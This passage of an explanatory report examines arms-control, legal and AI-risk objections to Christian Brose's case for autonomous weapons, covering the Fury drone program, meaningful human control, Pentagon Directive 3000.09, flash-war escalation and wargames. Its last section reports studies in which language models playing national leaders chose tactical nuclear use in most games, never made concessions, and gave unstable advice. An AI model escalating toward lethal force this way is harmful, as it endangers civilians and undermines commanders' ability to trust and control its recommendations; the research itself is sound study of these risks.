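# Arms control and AI safety objections to Christian Brose's case for autonomous weapons

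## Brose's case for autonomous weapons and who objects to it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments, campaigners and researchers have argued for more than a decade over whether to build, limit or ban such weapons. Christian Brose, an American defense executive, argues that the United States must field autonomous systems in very large numbers to deter China from starting a war. Arms control advocates, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and writers on the risks of advanced AI object to this policy, although most criticize it in general terms without mentioning Brose.

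Brose advised Condoleezza Rice and Senator John McCain, served as staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and then joined Anduril Industries, a company that makes drones, sensors, weapons and the software that runs them. He is now its president and chief strategy officer, and he has a commercial stake in the argument because Anduril sells much of what he says the country should buy. He made the case first in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2019), an essay for Foreign Affairs, then at length in his book *The Kill Chain* (2020), and again in a New York Times interview, Ross Douthat's *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century* (2026). His ideas seem to predate the job, since he told Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the book grew out of problems he had worked on in the Senate (*Transcript: The Kill Chain*, 2020).

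### Autonomous weapons and piloted drones

The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches its video from a distance, steers it and decides when to strike. Much of the drone warfare in Ukraine works this way. Brose told Douthat that the small attack drones there can fly with or without a pilot, but he did not think either side had automated much yet. He expected more automation if Ukraine began sending large numbers of long-range drones deep into Russia.

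Many machines fall between the two. An aircraft may take off, navigate and tell a missile from an airliner on its own while a person decides whether to fire. It is highly automated but, under the definition above, not an autonomous weapon. Brose dislikes treating autonomy as a property of machines at all. He told Clark that the word describes a relationship in which a human delegates tasks to someone or something else. That seems right, and it complicates any attempt to draw a line, because the same aircraft can fall on either side depending on which tasks its operators delegate to it.

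### The argument, step by step

For thirty or forty years, Brose told Douthat, American planners assumed they would enter any war with better technology than the enemy, win quickly and lose few ships or planes. He said this led the United States to buy small numbers of aircraft carriers, submarines and F-35 fighters. He calls these weapons "exquisite", meaning sophisticated, scarce and very hard to produce. He sees the same pattern in munitions. Citing public reports, he said American forces fired about eight years' production of Tomahawk cruise missiles in the opening days and weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. By his figures, spending on weapons of this class has roughly tripled over ten years, while output has risen by 14 percent for one munition and 23 percent for another.

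In Brose's account, China studied how Americans fight and spent three decades building forces that could destroy America's few large platforms, or at least keep them too far away to help Taiwan or Japan. His Foreign Affairs essay argues that cheap commercial sensors and small satellites are making it hard for anything large to hide, and that stealth technology "is living on borrowed time." On this view, spending more on the same kinds of ships and planes would just give China more targets.

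Brose organized the book around the kill chain, the series of steps from understanding a situation, through deciding what to do, to acting, usually by striking a target. He argues that the side that completes these chains faster, and completes more of them at once, will win because the other side's commanders will face more decisions than they can keep up with. His early example is Russia's war in Ukraine after 2014, where Russian forces cut the time between a drone spotting a Ukrainian unit and rockets striking it to a few minutes. Brose wanted the Pentagon to copy baseball's turn to measuring team results. Its leaders would hold back some money each year and award it to whatever shortened kill chains against a specific operational problem, whether the equipment was old or new.

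Brose's answer is a force of many small, cheap, expendable and highly autonomous machines. In the essay, he imagines dozens of uncrewed vessels carrying missiles where the Navy now has one destroyer. He reasons that the United States wins over time if an enemy must spend more time and money destroying American machines than the United States spends replacing them. The machines need autonomy because the number of people available limits how many the military can operate. Brose pointed out to Clark that today's "unmanned" aircraft need many people to support them, and that tens of thousands of Americans in uniform spend their days processing sensor data. He wants one person to command many machines instead.

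The program's stated purpose is to prevent a war, and Brose told Douthat that Anduril measures its success by whether a war over Taiwan is avoided. Under his plan, American bases and carriers would become defensible and more robotic systems built for Pacific distances would join them, so that attacking Taiwan would bring China unacceptable losses. Anduril already supplies Taiwan's armed forces directly, with the U.S. government's approval. The claim about deterrence is the least supported step in Brose's argument. He explains why such a force might fight better, but mostly assumes that a force that fights better also deters. He says much less about what China would build in response, though he grants that any American advantage will be "fleeting."

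Brose's objection to costly platforms is a reason to field more systems, but it does not show that machines should choose whom to attack. One officer could direct fifty drones and still approve each strike if the radio links held and there was time to think. The case for autonomous weapons in the strict sense therefore rests on Brose's reasons for doubting that there will be time or a working link: jamming, the volume of incoming fire, and air defense that must finish a kill chain within seconds. Those reasons are strong for shooting down missiles but much less obvious for hunting targets on the ground. Brose would set a far higher bar for offensive use, and in 2019 he wanted autonomy only "to the extent that is ethically acceptable." In his model for managing it, which he calls human command and machine control, people set goals and limits, and machines carry out delegated tasks within them.

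### From the 2019 essay to the 2026 interview

Brose's diagnosis has barely changed in seven years, but his remedy has softened. In the essay he wrote that a military of few, large, expensive and heavily crewed systems "will not survive on future battlefields," though he allowed that autonomous systems might depend on aircraft carriers for some time. A year later he told Clark that the best solution to a given problem could be all old systems, all new ones or a mixture. By 2026 he was endorsing what the Pentagon calls a "high-low mix," in which cheaper and more autonomous weapons join the carriers, submarines and F-35s. He said "we need that" of the expensive systems, and he did not think the war in Ukraine had made them obsolete.

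Brose's evidence has also changed. In 2019 he was mostly extrapolating, partly from Russia's artillery and more from technologies such as quantum sensors that he admitted were years away. In 2026 he could point to Ukraine, which in his view would have lost without cheap, precise drones, and to Iran, which kept threatening the Strait of Hormuz with attack drones and robotic boats after losing much of its conventional force. Both wars support his claims about cost and numbers. They support his case for autonomy less strongly, since he himself says that people still pilot the drones in Ukraine. Neither war involved Pacific distances or an opponent with China's means, as he concedes when he says that America should learn from Ukraine's weapons without copying them.

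Brose talks more about manufacturing in the interview than in the essay, which focused on a failure of imagination in Washington. He repeatedly returns to how many weapons the country can make and how fast it can change them once an enemy adapts. This also fairly describes the business of Anduril, which had just raised $5 billion in private capital.

### A robotic fighter

Anduril is putting Brose's case into practice with one of its bigger projects, the FQ-44, also called Fury, an uncrewed jet for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program. Its test versions are called YFQ-44A. Brose describes one pilot flying with three, four or five of these jets as wingmen and taking risks with them that nobody would take with a crewed airplane.

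On June 17, 2026, the Air Force gave production contracts to Anduril and to General Atomics, which makes a competing aircraft, the FQ-42. In *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* (2026), the service set a goal of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. By September the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. The Air Force has not disclosed the price. Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, estimated it at under $30 million per aircraft, based on an officer's remark that the program was meeting its target of about a third of an F-35's cost.

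Anduril finished the first Fury from its Ohio factory on July 27, after 126 days of work, Ryan (2026) reports in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*. The production line can build up to 150 a year. Earlier that month, a test aircraft fired an inert air-to-air missile at a simulated target, Air Force Times reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). At the end of July the Fury was still in development, and Air Force units in Nevada were using test aircraft to work out weapons loading, maintenance and operating procedures. In early October an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. Stassis (2026) writes in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the pilot gave the aircraft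 high-level directives and acted as an airborne "quarterback."

Brose told Douthat that the Fury is "fully autonomous," launching without human control and firing weapons under human supervision. The Air Force's account of the missile test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), instead says that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator alone decides on any release. It also quotes a general who says that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits that the pilot sets. Most likely, a person orders the shot and the machine performs the steps that follow. If so, the Fury falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, at least under present policy.

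The software may change, as may the policy. Brose says Lattice, Anduril's own software, makes the aircraft special, but the Air Force is buying the mission software separately from the airframe. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to supply it, and the Air Force plans to pick a main provider by summer 2027. An Anduril jet could therefore run a rival's software, and nobody outside the competition can yet say much about how the finished system will behave.

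The Fury's price is a separate problem. When Douthat remarked that the aircraft sounded very high-end, Brose agreed but said it still cost a fraction of an F-35. That is true, but his 2019 argument was about machines that cost less to replace than to destroy. An air-to-air missile costs far less than $30 million, so the exchange favors the United States only if China has to fire many missiles, or lose aircraft of its own, for each Fury it shoots down. The Fury makes obvious sense as a way to spare pilots and expensive fighters, but it is quite different from the cheap, expendable swarm described in the essay.

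### The objectors

In 2019 Brose predicted that if the transition he advocated failed, the causes would be officials who had mastered the old system, pilots and ship drivers afraid for their jobs, defense companies with products to protect, and the members of Congress who hear from all of them. He did not expect ethical critics to stop it.

Mitchell White, a former Army officer, is one of the few critics to challenge Brose by name. In *#Reviewing The Kill Chain*, a review for the online journal The Strategy Bridge, White (2021) admired the chapters on Pentagon bureaucracy but thought little of the strategy that followed. He pointed out that Brose argues new technology could not save America if it kept its existing way of war, but then asks for large forces, and eventually factories, in Europe and Asia. White sees this as the old expeditionary model with different equipment, and Brose never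 explains how to protect it. The book also doesn't discuss cyber security, which is a strange omission in a plan for networked machines.

White complained that Brose gives ethics only "a few paragraphs" and uses them to recast remote warfare as more ethical than the current approach. White's footnote cites eight pages of the e-book, so the discussion may be a little longer than the review implies. White's larger worry is that fighting by remote machines "at scale may occur long before politics can catch up." White also wrote that fear of "technological overmatch," meaning defeat by an enemy with better technology, is the only narrative tool Brose uses to persuade. This is a fair description of the book's tone and also fits the essay, which closes on the prospect of the United States' destruction. It is weaker as a rebuttal, because a frightening claim can be true and White offers no evidence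 that Brose exaggerates what China has built.

The broader opposition comes from three directions, and its members mostly argue against autonomous weapons or military AI in general.

- The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations, wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and require meaningful human control over the use of force.
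- Arms control advocates want governments to agree on limits and safeguards that make an accidental war, or one that escalates against the leaders' wishes, less likely.
- AI risk writers want states to avoid a military race that puts AI in charge of force before anyone can make it reliable, and some of them also fear that advanced AI will come to pursue aims that people can no longer correct.

"Meaningful human control" is the demand that people understand, decide on and be able to stop each use of force, though its exact content is disputed. The Air Force's rule that a human must decide on every weapon release by the Fury would partly meet this demand. Brose's case allows for more autonomy than that rule does. Asked about a future in which human approval becomes a rubber stamp, he told Douthat that he could "absolutely" imagine the United States building lethal autonomous weapons and using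 them inside a declared war zone.

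## Arguments from ethics and law about human control

Brose would release autonomous weapons into declared war zones. Whether those weapons are still under human control depends on what control means and when someone has to exercise it. Campaigners and lawyers answer both questions fairly exactly, and most of their objections to autonomous weapons follow from those answers.

### What meaningful human control requires

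Article 36, a British organization that campaigns to limit the harm weapons do, has called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks." Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, developed the idea with the political scientist Heather Roff in a briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The paper starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding what is going on, has no substantive control.

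Roff and Moyes then list what human control requires. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must know what outcome is sought, how the weapon works and where it will be used. A person must act while that information is still accurate, there must be some way to intervene afterwards, and identifiable people must be accountable for the result. For very fast machines, Roff and Moyes would accept intervention by another system, so the intervention need not always be human.

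Their legal argument is stricter. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions for civilians. Roff and Moyes infer that a human being must make this judgment attack by attack, at the tactical level, so a general's order covering a whole campaign does not suffice. A weapon could not move from one attack to the next unless a person ordered it to. (The United States has never ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.)

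Roff and Moyes admit that the law sets no limit on the size or duration of an attack. Drones sent against one armored column for an hour are plausibly making one attack. But a government could also describe a three-day hunt for radars across a province as one attack, and the requirement would then mean very little.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was already calling for a ban in 2016. The treaty it wants would ban autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate the weapons are. It would allow a supervised gun that shoots down missiles but not a drone that hunts soldiers on its own, even in a desert with no civilians. Brose told Douthat that banning the technology outright because it is new is "not a sophisticated position," but the Campaign's proposal is narrower than the ban he described. Brose was equally dismissive of people who think America must simply copy its rivals.

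### Weighing a life

The dignity argument holds that killing a person can be right only if someone who understands what a life is worth has decided on it. A machine matches sensor readings to a category without that understanding, so it wrongs the person it selects and kills, even where a soldier could lawfully have fired. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions on autonomous weapons in this year's defense bill, put the argument this way in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm."

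This argument does not depend on how often machines make mistakes, so better engineering cannot answer it. But its first premise implies that a great deal of ordinary warfare is wrong too. An artillery crew shelling a map coordinate never weighs the lives of the particular people there. Defenders can reply that the crew at least chose the place and the moment, but so does a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a small area for ten minutes. The difference is then one of degree, and depends on how much the commander knew about who would die. The argument seems most convincing against machines that pick out individual people, and it hardly applies to machines that shoot at missiles.

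Brose does not address the dignity argument directly in his essay or his two interviews. The closest he comes is claiming in the Foreign Affairs essay that machines will relieve people of menial work and leave them more time for moral decisions. Human command and machine control, a phrase he credits to Clark and Dan Patt, is meant to divide work this way. He told Clark he would delegate lower-level, more technical and repetitive tasks, such as processing sensor data. Few people would object to delegating those tasks, but the dignity argument concerns only the choice of whom to kill, which is not menial. *The Kill Chain book review*, on American University's website, finds Brose uneasy on this point too, and quotes him describing the use of "killer robots" as "neither expected nor wanted."

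### Who answers for a mistake

The accountability argument has more steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a wrongful killing only if that person intended it, or could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. In complicated surroundings, an autonomous weapon will sometimes kill in ways that no commander, operator or designer could have foreseen.
3. The weapon itself cannot bear blame or punishment.
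4. So there will be wrongful killings for which nobody can fairly answer.

Human Rights Watch called this the "accountability gap" in 2015. The second premise is the disputable one. War already causes deaths for which no one is culpable, for instance when a shell has a faulty fuse, so autonomous weapons raise a new problem only if they make such deaths common or if someone has knowingly accepted the weapons' unpredictability. Doing so looks like recklessness, but according to Roff and Moyes, international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities. Roff has suggested an analogy with the dolphins and other marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who failed to train the animal properly would be guilty of dereliction of duty.

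Brose compares controlling autonomous weapons to commanding soldiers. He told Clark that superiors have always controlled subordinates by setting clear parameters, training and testing them, and coming to trust them with particular tasks. He expects the same process to work for machines.

This is a reasonable account of how trust develops but a poor account of blame. When a soldier commits a war crime, the soldier is the first person to stand trial, and a commander who did not order the crime answers for failing to prevent or punish it. If a machine takes the soldier's place, there is no first defendant. Roff and Moyes would treat the weapon as a tool and hold its user responsible, and they mention strict liability (responsibility without proof of fault) as a possible refinement. Strict liability would close the gap, but it would mean giving up the first premise.

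American policy has moved toward holding specific people responsible. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI and national security, as keeping commanders at every level personally accountable. A court would therefore know whom to question, but that does not make it fair to blame a captain who had no part in testing the software and no way to predict what it did.

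Roff and Moyes also want accountability to extend to the organizations that produce such systems. When Douthat asked about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Brose said that companies should not veto particular uses of their products. He thinks elected officials should decide, and a company that cannot accept this should walk away. That is a defensible position on who decides how to use a weapon, but it leaves open who is accountable for a software defect that only the maker could have found.

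### The rubber stamp

A person controls a strike only if they have the time and information to refuse it. Military competition shortens that time and increases the number of machines each person supervises. Past some point, supervisors can only approve strikes and no longer control them, even though the procedure still includes a human.

William Hartung, a researcher on the arms industry, directs this objection at Brose by name in *Venture Capitalists Are Gunning for New Frontiers in Techno-War* (2024), an article in The Nation. He argues that as the time for decisions shrinks, "the temptation to take humans 'out of the loop' will only grow." In his view, machines with "no moral compass" and the faults of any complex software would then decide who lives. The article wrongly identifies Brose as chief strategy officer of Palantir, a different defense technology company, but the mistake does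 not affect the argument. Hartung grants that much of Brose's criticism of the big defense contractors "rings true."

Brose could reply that a shorter kill chain does not require a shorter decision, because most of the time saved could come from processing data and passing messages faster. If software finds a target ten minutes sooner, the commander could spend one of those minutes thinking. But if speed wins wars, as Brose holds, every minute spent thinking reduces the advantage. His account of how to win therefore supports Hartung's prediction, although Hartung offers no evidence about how people behave under this pressure. That evidence could come from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite reason to doubt it.

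The number of machines matters as much as the speed. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, report in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that a typical strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people. Brose wants to invert that ratio. For example, if an officer supervised fifty drones and each requested approval for a strike once every five minutes, the officer would receive ten requests a minute, which leaves six seconds for each and no time for anything else.

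Bondar and Mande favor more autonomy, but one of their points helps the critics. They say officials usually look at the drone or missile to decide whether a weapon is autonomous, but the software directing it may be what combines the sensor feeds, selects the target and assigns a weapon to strike it. They would count that software as an autonomous weapon if it can do this without further human intervention. Brose told Douthat that Anduril's Lattice is what the military calls a fire-control system, since "you are literally controlling acts of violence through software." Such software falls outside Bondar and Mande's definition if an officer approves whatever it proposes, even if the officer contributes almost nothing to the decision.

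Douthat raised this worry with Brose, asking about a future in which policy requires a human in the loop for offensive strikes, but the midlevel soldier never wants to be the one who says no to the AI. Brose could imagine that happening. He called the matter "highly contextual" and turned to areas of active hostilities, which are declared war zones where a government lowers its threshold for using force. The government warns ships and aircraft to stay out, then delegates more of the fighting to machines. Because of the warning, Brose argued, commanders have "much higher assurance" that they will not kill civilians or their own people. He had proposed the same idea in 2019 as a possible answer to the moral dilemmas of lethal autonomous weapons.

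This does not answer Douthat's question, which was whether the person who approves a strike really decides anything. Brose described a place where it might be acceptable for nobody to decide on individual strikes, and he conceded the point about rubber-stamping. The concession has some merit, because openly delegating decisions within a boundary is more honest than pretending that a soldier with six seconds is exercising judgment. A senior official would also have to answer for drawing the boundary.

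The arrangement's safety depends on civilians being outside the declared zone. Brose's examples were fishermen, merchant sailors and aircraft. His reasoning is good at sea, because a large vessel that stays in the zone after a warning is probably there to fight. But Taiwan has about 23 million inhabitants, and declaring a zone there would not make them all leave. The law of war protects civilians who stay, even if they were warned, as well as soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. The decision to declare a zone is also made far above the tactical level at which Roff and Moyes want human judgment.

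Two of Brose's other answers are better. He would set a higher bar for attack than for defense, which makes sense because people die when a missile isn't stopped in time. But he doesn't say how high the bar should be, and a few minutes later he justifies delegating more to machines inside a war zone by the need to gain an advantage or avoid losing one, which applies just as well to attack.

Brose's other answer is that the pilot should fly near the robotic Fury jets, because an enemy may jam longer radio links. He called this closeness necessary for using the technology ethically. One pilot could plausibly supervise three to five aircraft, but such supervision is much harder to imagine for the large swarms in his 2019 essay.

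### Fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier

Brose's standard for acceptable error would apply even where supervision fails. In *The Kill Chain*, a review for the National Defense University's journal PRISM, Hammes (2021) reports that Brose does not require an autonomous weapon to make perfect decisions, only better ones than humans make under the stress of combat. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, a machine will probably become better than "a scared 19-year-old" at telling tanks from other vehicles.

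Perfection is the wrong test, since no army has ever met it, but an error rate leaves out the number of strikes, and Brose wants machines partly because they allow many more. Suppose soldiers make mistakes in 5 percent of 100 strikes, and machines in 2 percent of 1,000. The soldiers make 5 mistakes and the machines make 20. The machines are better by Brose's standard, yet they make four times as many mistakes. To keep the total at 5, their error rate would have to fall to 0.5 percent. Brose could reply that commanders choose how many strikes to order, and that more strikes might replace heavier bombing or end a war sooner. He may be right, but his defense would then depend on what the strikes achieve, not on the error rate alone.

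Machines can also fail together, which soldiers rarely do, because frightened teenage soldiers make different mistakes from one another and some of them hesitate. If the 1,000 strikes in the example go wrong independently, there will nearly always be between about 10 and 30 mistakes. But copies of one system can share a fault. If there is instead a 2 percent chance that an enemy decoy or a bad software update fools every machine at once, the average is still 20 mistakes, but there is a 98 percent chance of none and a 2 percent chance of 1,000.

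Testers can measure whether a machine is better than a person at telling a tank from a truck, which is a matter of recognition. They would struggle to agree on the right answers for decisions that take judgment, such as whether the men beside the tank are trying to surrender, or whether destroying it is worth the risk to a nearby house.

Brose's own experience gives some reason to doubt his confidence in testing. He told Douthat that autonomous systems are "by nature very finicky," and that they perceive a new environment differently and need some retraining for it. He also said that products that did work on arrival in Ukraine stopped working within weeks or months. Test results from an American range are therefore a weaker guide to performance on the first night of a war over Taiwan than the comparison with a trained soldier suggests. Brose's answer is constant retesting and modification,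 which is sensible, but the enemy keeps changing its methods while the tests are under way.

### What Pentagon policy requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). This report uses its definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive requires that such weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

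The directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, which is close to Brose's distinction between attack and defense. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that people who authorize or operate the weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

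The directive does not forbid lethal autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Brose correctly told Douthat that the important thing was what it "doesn't say." He approves of its breadth because he thinks military bureaucracies are too cautious to send unproven machines into battle. An advocate of meaningful human control would see the word "appropriate" as the directive's weakness, because the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

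The latest published version dates from January 2023. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements," Breaking Defense reported. NSPM-11 ordered another update within 90 days of June 5, 2026, and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December the Pentagon had apparently published no new text.

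Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points to a gap that the update could close. Some weapons are already technically able to act autonomously and are "semi-autonomous" only because of doctrine and policy, so a commander could change their status with an order, without altering the machine.

Congress may put some of this into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility while largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents and share safety test results with Congress, but NOTUS found that it does not specify what human judgment would involve. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organizing to use the weapons. An internal memo has set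 deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, Vincent (2026) reported on December 2 in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Control before the attack

The best defense of Brose's position begins with the claim that people control a weapon mainly through decisions other than the one to fire. They decide what the weapon is for, which objects it should recognize, how to test it, where and for how long it may operate, and when to withdraw it. They make these decisions over months, with specialists and lawyers, and keep written records that an investigator can read later. A tired lieutenant approving a target from a blurred image may add very little. Over a tightly limited autonomous weapon's whole life, more human judgment could go into its use than into a scared 19-year-old's use of a rifle.

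*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter published by the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, argues that a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise, rigorously constrained AI option is available "does not preserve moral innocence by abstention." That choice could kill civilians whom the machine would have spared. This is a serious reply, especially to the dignity argument, which can seem to give more weight to how people die than to how many die. But the chapter also describes the AI option as "less proven," so the commander would have to trust its precision before it was fully established.

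Roff and Moyes accept part of this defense. They too want control before, during and after the use of force, and agree that design and training shape everything that follows. But they deny that early decisions can replace a judgment about the particular attack, because the people who made those decisions did not know what the commander can find out at the time. How much this matters depends on where the weapon is used. The designer of a ship's missile defense can foresee most of the situations that could arise in a few seconds of use, but nobody who writes software for a ground-attack drone can know who will be sheltering in a particular school two years later.

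## Wargames, experiments and accidents: evidence on escalation and loss of control

The people who write a drone's software also cannot know how an enemy's software will respond to it. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that this could cause a "flash war," in which machines escalate a clash faster than people can stop it. The political scientist Frank Sauer had made a similar case in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), where he used it to argue for a ban. Both were discussing autonomous weapons in general, not Brose's plan.

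### How a clash could outrun its commanders

Combined and applied to a crisis at sea, the two accounts run roughly like this:

1. Each side fears that the slower force will lose, so it lets machines make more of the decisions. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked how America would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide badly but faster.
2. During a crisis, both sides move these forces close to each other.
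3. A machine fires by mistake, or mistakes a harmless maneuver for an attack.
4. The other side's machines return fire within seconds, which sets off more firing from the first side.
5. Leaders learn of the clash after ships have sunk. Neither government can tell whether the other ordered the attack.

Scharre compares this to flash crashes in stock markets, where trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before anyone can step in. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading, but battlefields have none, as Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018). Ending such a war could be as hard as containing it, a problem that CNAS (2021), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, has also raised. Soldiers can follow a vague order such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war," but Scharre doubts that machines would understand the consequences of their actions as soldiers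 do.

Sauer adds that nobody can train for, test or foresee what happens when two opposing swarms meet. He also worries about small, stealthy weapons that seem able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces or command posts in a surprise attack. In a note to his later article, *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), he recalls that the physicist Jürgen Altmann saw in 2004 how fast autonomous weapons on both sides would create pressure to attack early. In that case, leaders would start the war deliberately, out of fear.

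The comparison with markets probably exaggerates how quickly a conflict between autonomous weapons would escalate. A trade takes milliseconds, but a drone boat needs hours to cross the Taiwan Strait, and launchers run out of missiles. A local clash could be over in minutes, but attacks on mainland bases would need new orders unless leaders had also delegated the decision to launch them. Scharre himself expects large-scale machine warfare to be several decades away. The more immediate danger is a short clash that kills sailors on both sides and leaves both governments with bad information, which is enough for inadvertent escalation.

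### A wargame with autonomous forces

RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which players fought over East Asia with large autonomous forces on both sides. RAND reported that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, has published an account of the moves. The United States and Japan held an exercise near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defenses set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the blockade, and it failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down.

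The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

In this account, speed seems to matter less than RAND's finding suggests. The Americans had time to puzzle over the destroyer, and the allies deliberated before they sank the submarine. The escalation came largely from an AI's move that nobody could interpret, and from uncrewed targets, which China may have thought it could destroy at little risk.

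The allies mostly kept decisions with people and put machines at the front, while China did the reverse. RAND considered the allied arrangement less likely to escalate, since people can intervene and losing a machine gives less reason for revenge. Brose's model of human command and machine control is fairly close to this, so the game partly supports him. But the allies also ceded the initiative to China, and Brose believes that the slower side loses. A commander who shared that belief would be tempted to hand decisions to machines, giving up the human control that made the allied force safer.

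A single game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is. On the other side, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found no observable effect on players' strategy in 2023 crisis games that randomly varied the level of AI. Those games tested how people plan when AI is present, not how two automated forces behave when shooting at each other.

### Language models in simulated crises

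Other researchers have put large language models in charge of imaginary countries. Anduril's aircraft use different software to fly and recognize targets, so the studies are poor evidence of how a Fury would behave. The studies are more relevant to the advice that commanders may get from AI while their machines are fighting.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

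At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats and shows of force, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

Deadlines made a large difference to one model, GPT-5.2. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all of those games. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent of the time. Payne admits he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios they appeared in.

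Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move and an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. This resembles the misread accident in a flash war, except that the players didn't have to respond within seconds.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports a very different result. Their two AI-run countries avoided war, even after one of them gained new tactical nuclear weapons. The countries used nuclear weapons only after the analysts told one of them to settle the border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so it isn't clear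 whether the goal or the way players chose moves explains the different result. If the goal was responsible, anyone who plans to tell software to win a particular fight should be worried.

The largest of these studies is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI. It gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Almost all of these choices were threats. Gemini, the model most likely to choose nuclear use, did so in 1.9 percent of its answers.

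That figure is closer to Payne's 95 percent than it looks, because it is a rate per answer and his is a rate per game. His games averaged almost 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it. Payne's setup still produced far more nuclear use than this.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, although that game gave only one side nuclear weapons and ruled out retaliation. An officer who consults such a model once may get advice that a reworded question would reverse. These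 experiments are better evidence of this instability than of a general tendency to recommend war, and the instability makes it hard to trust a test run under one set of conditions.

### Automation bias and air defense accidents

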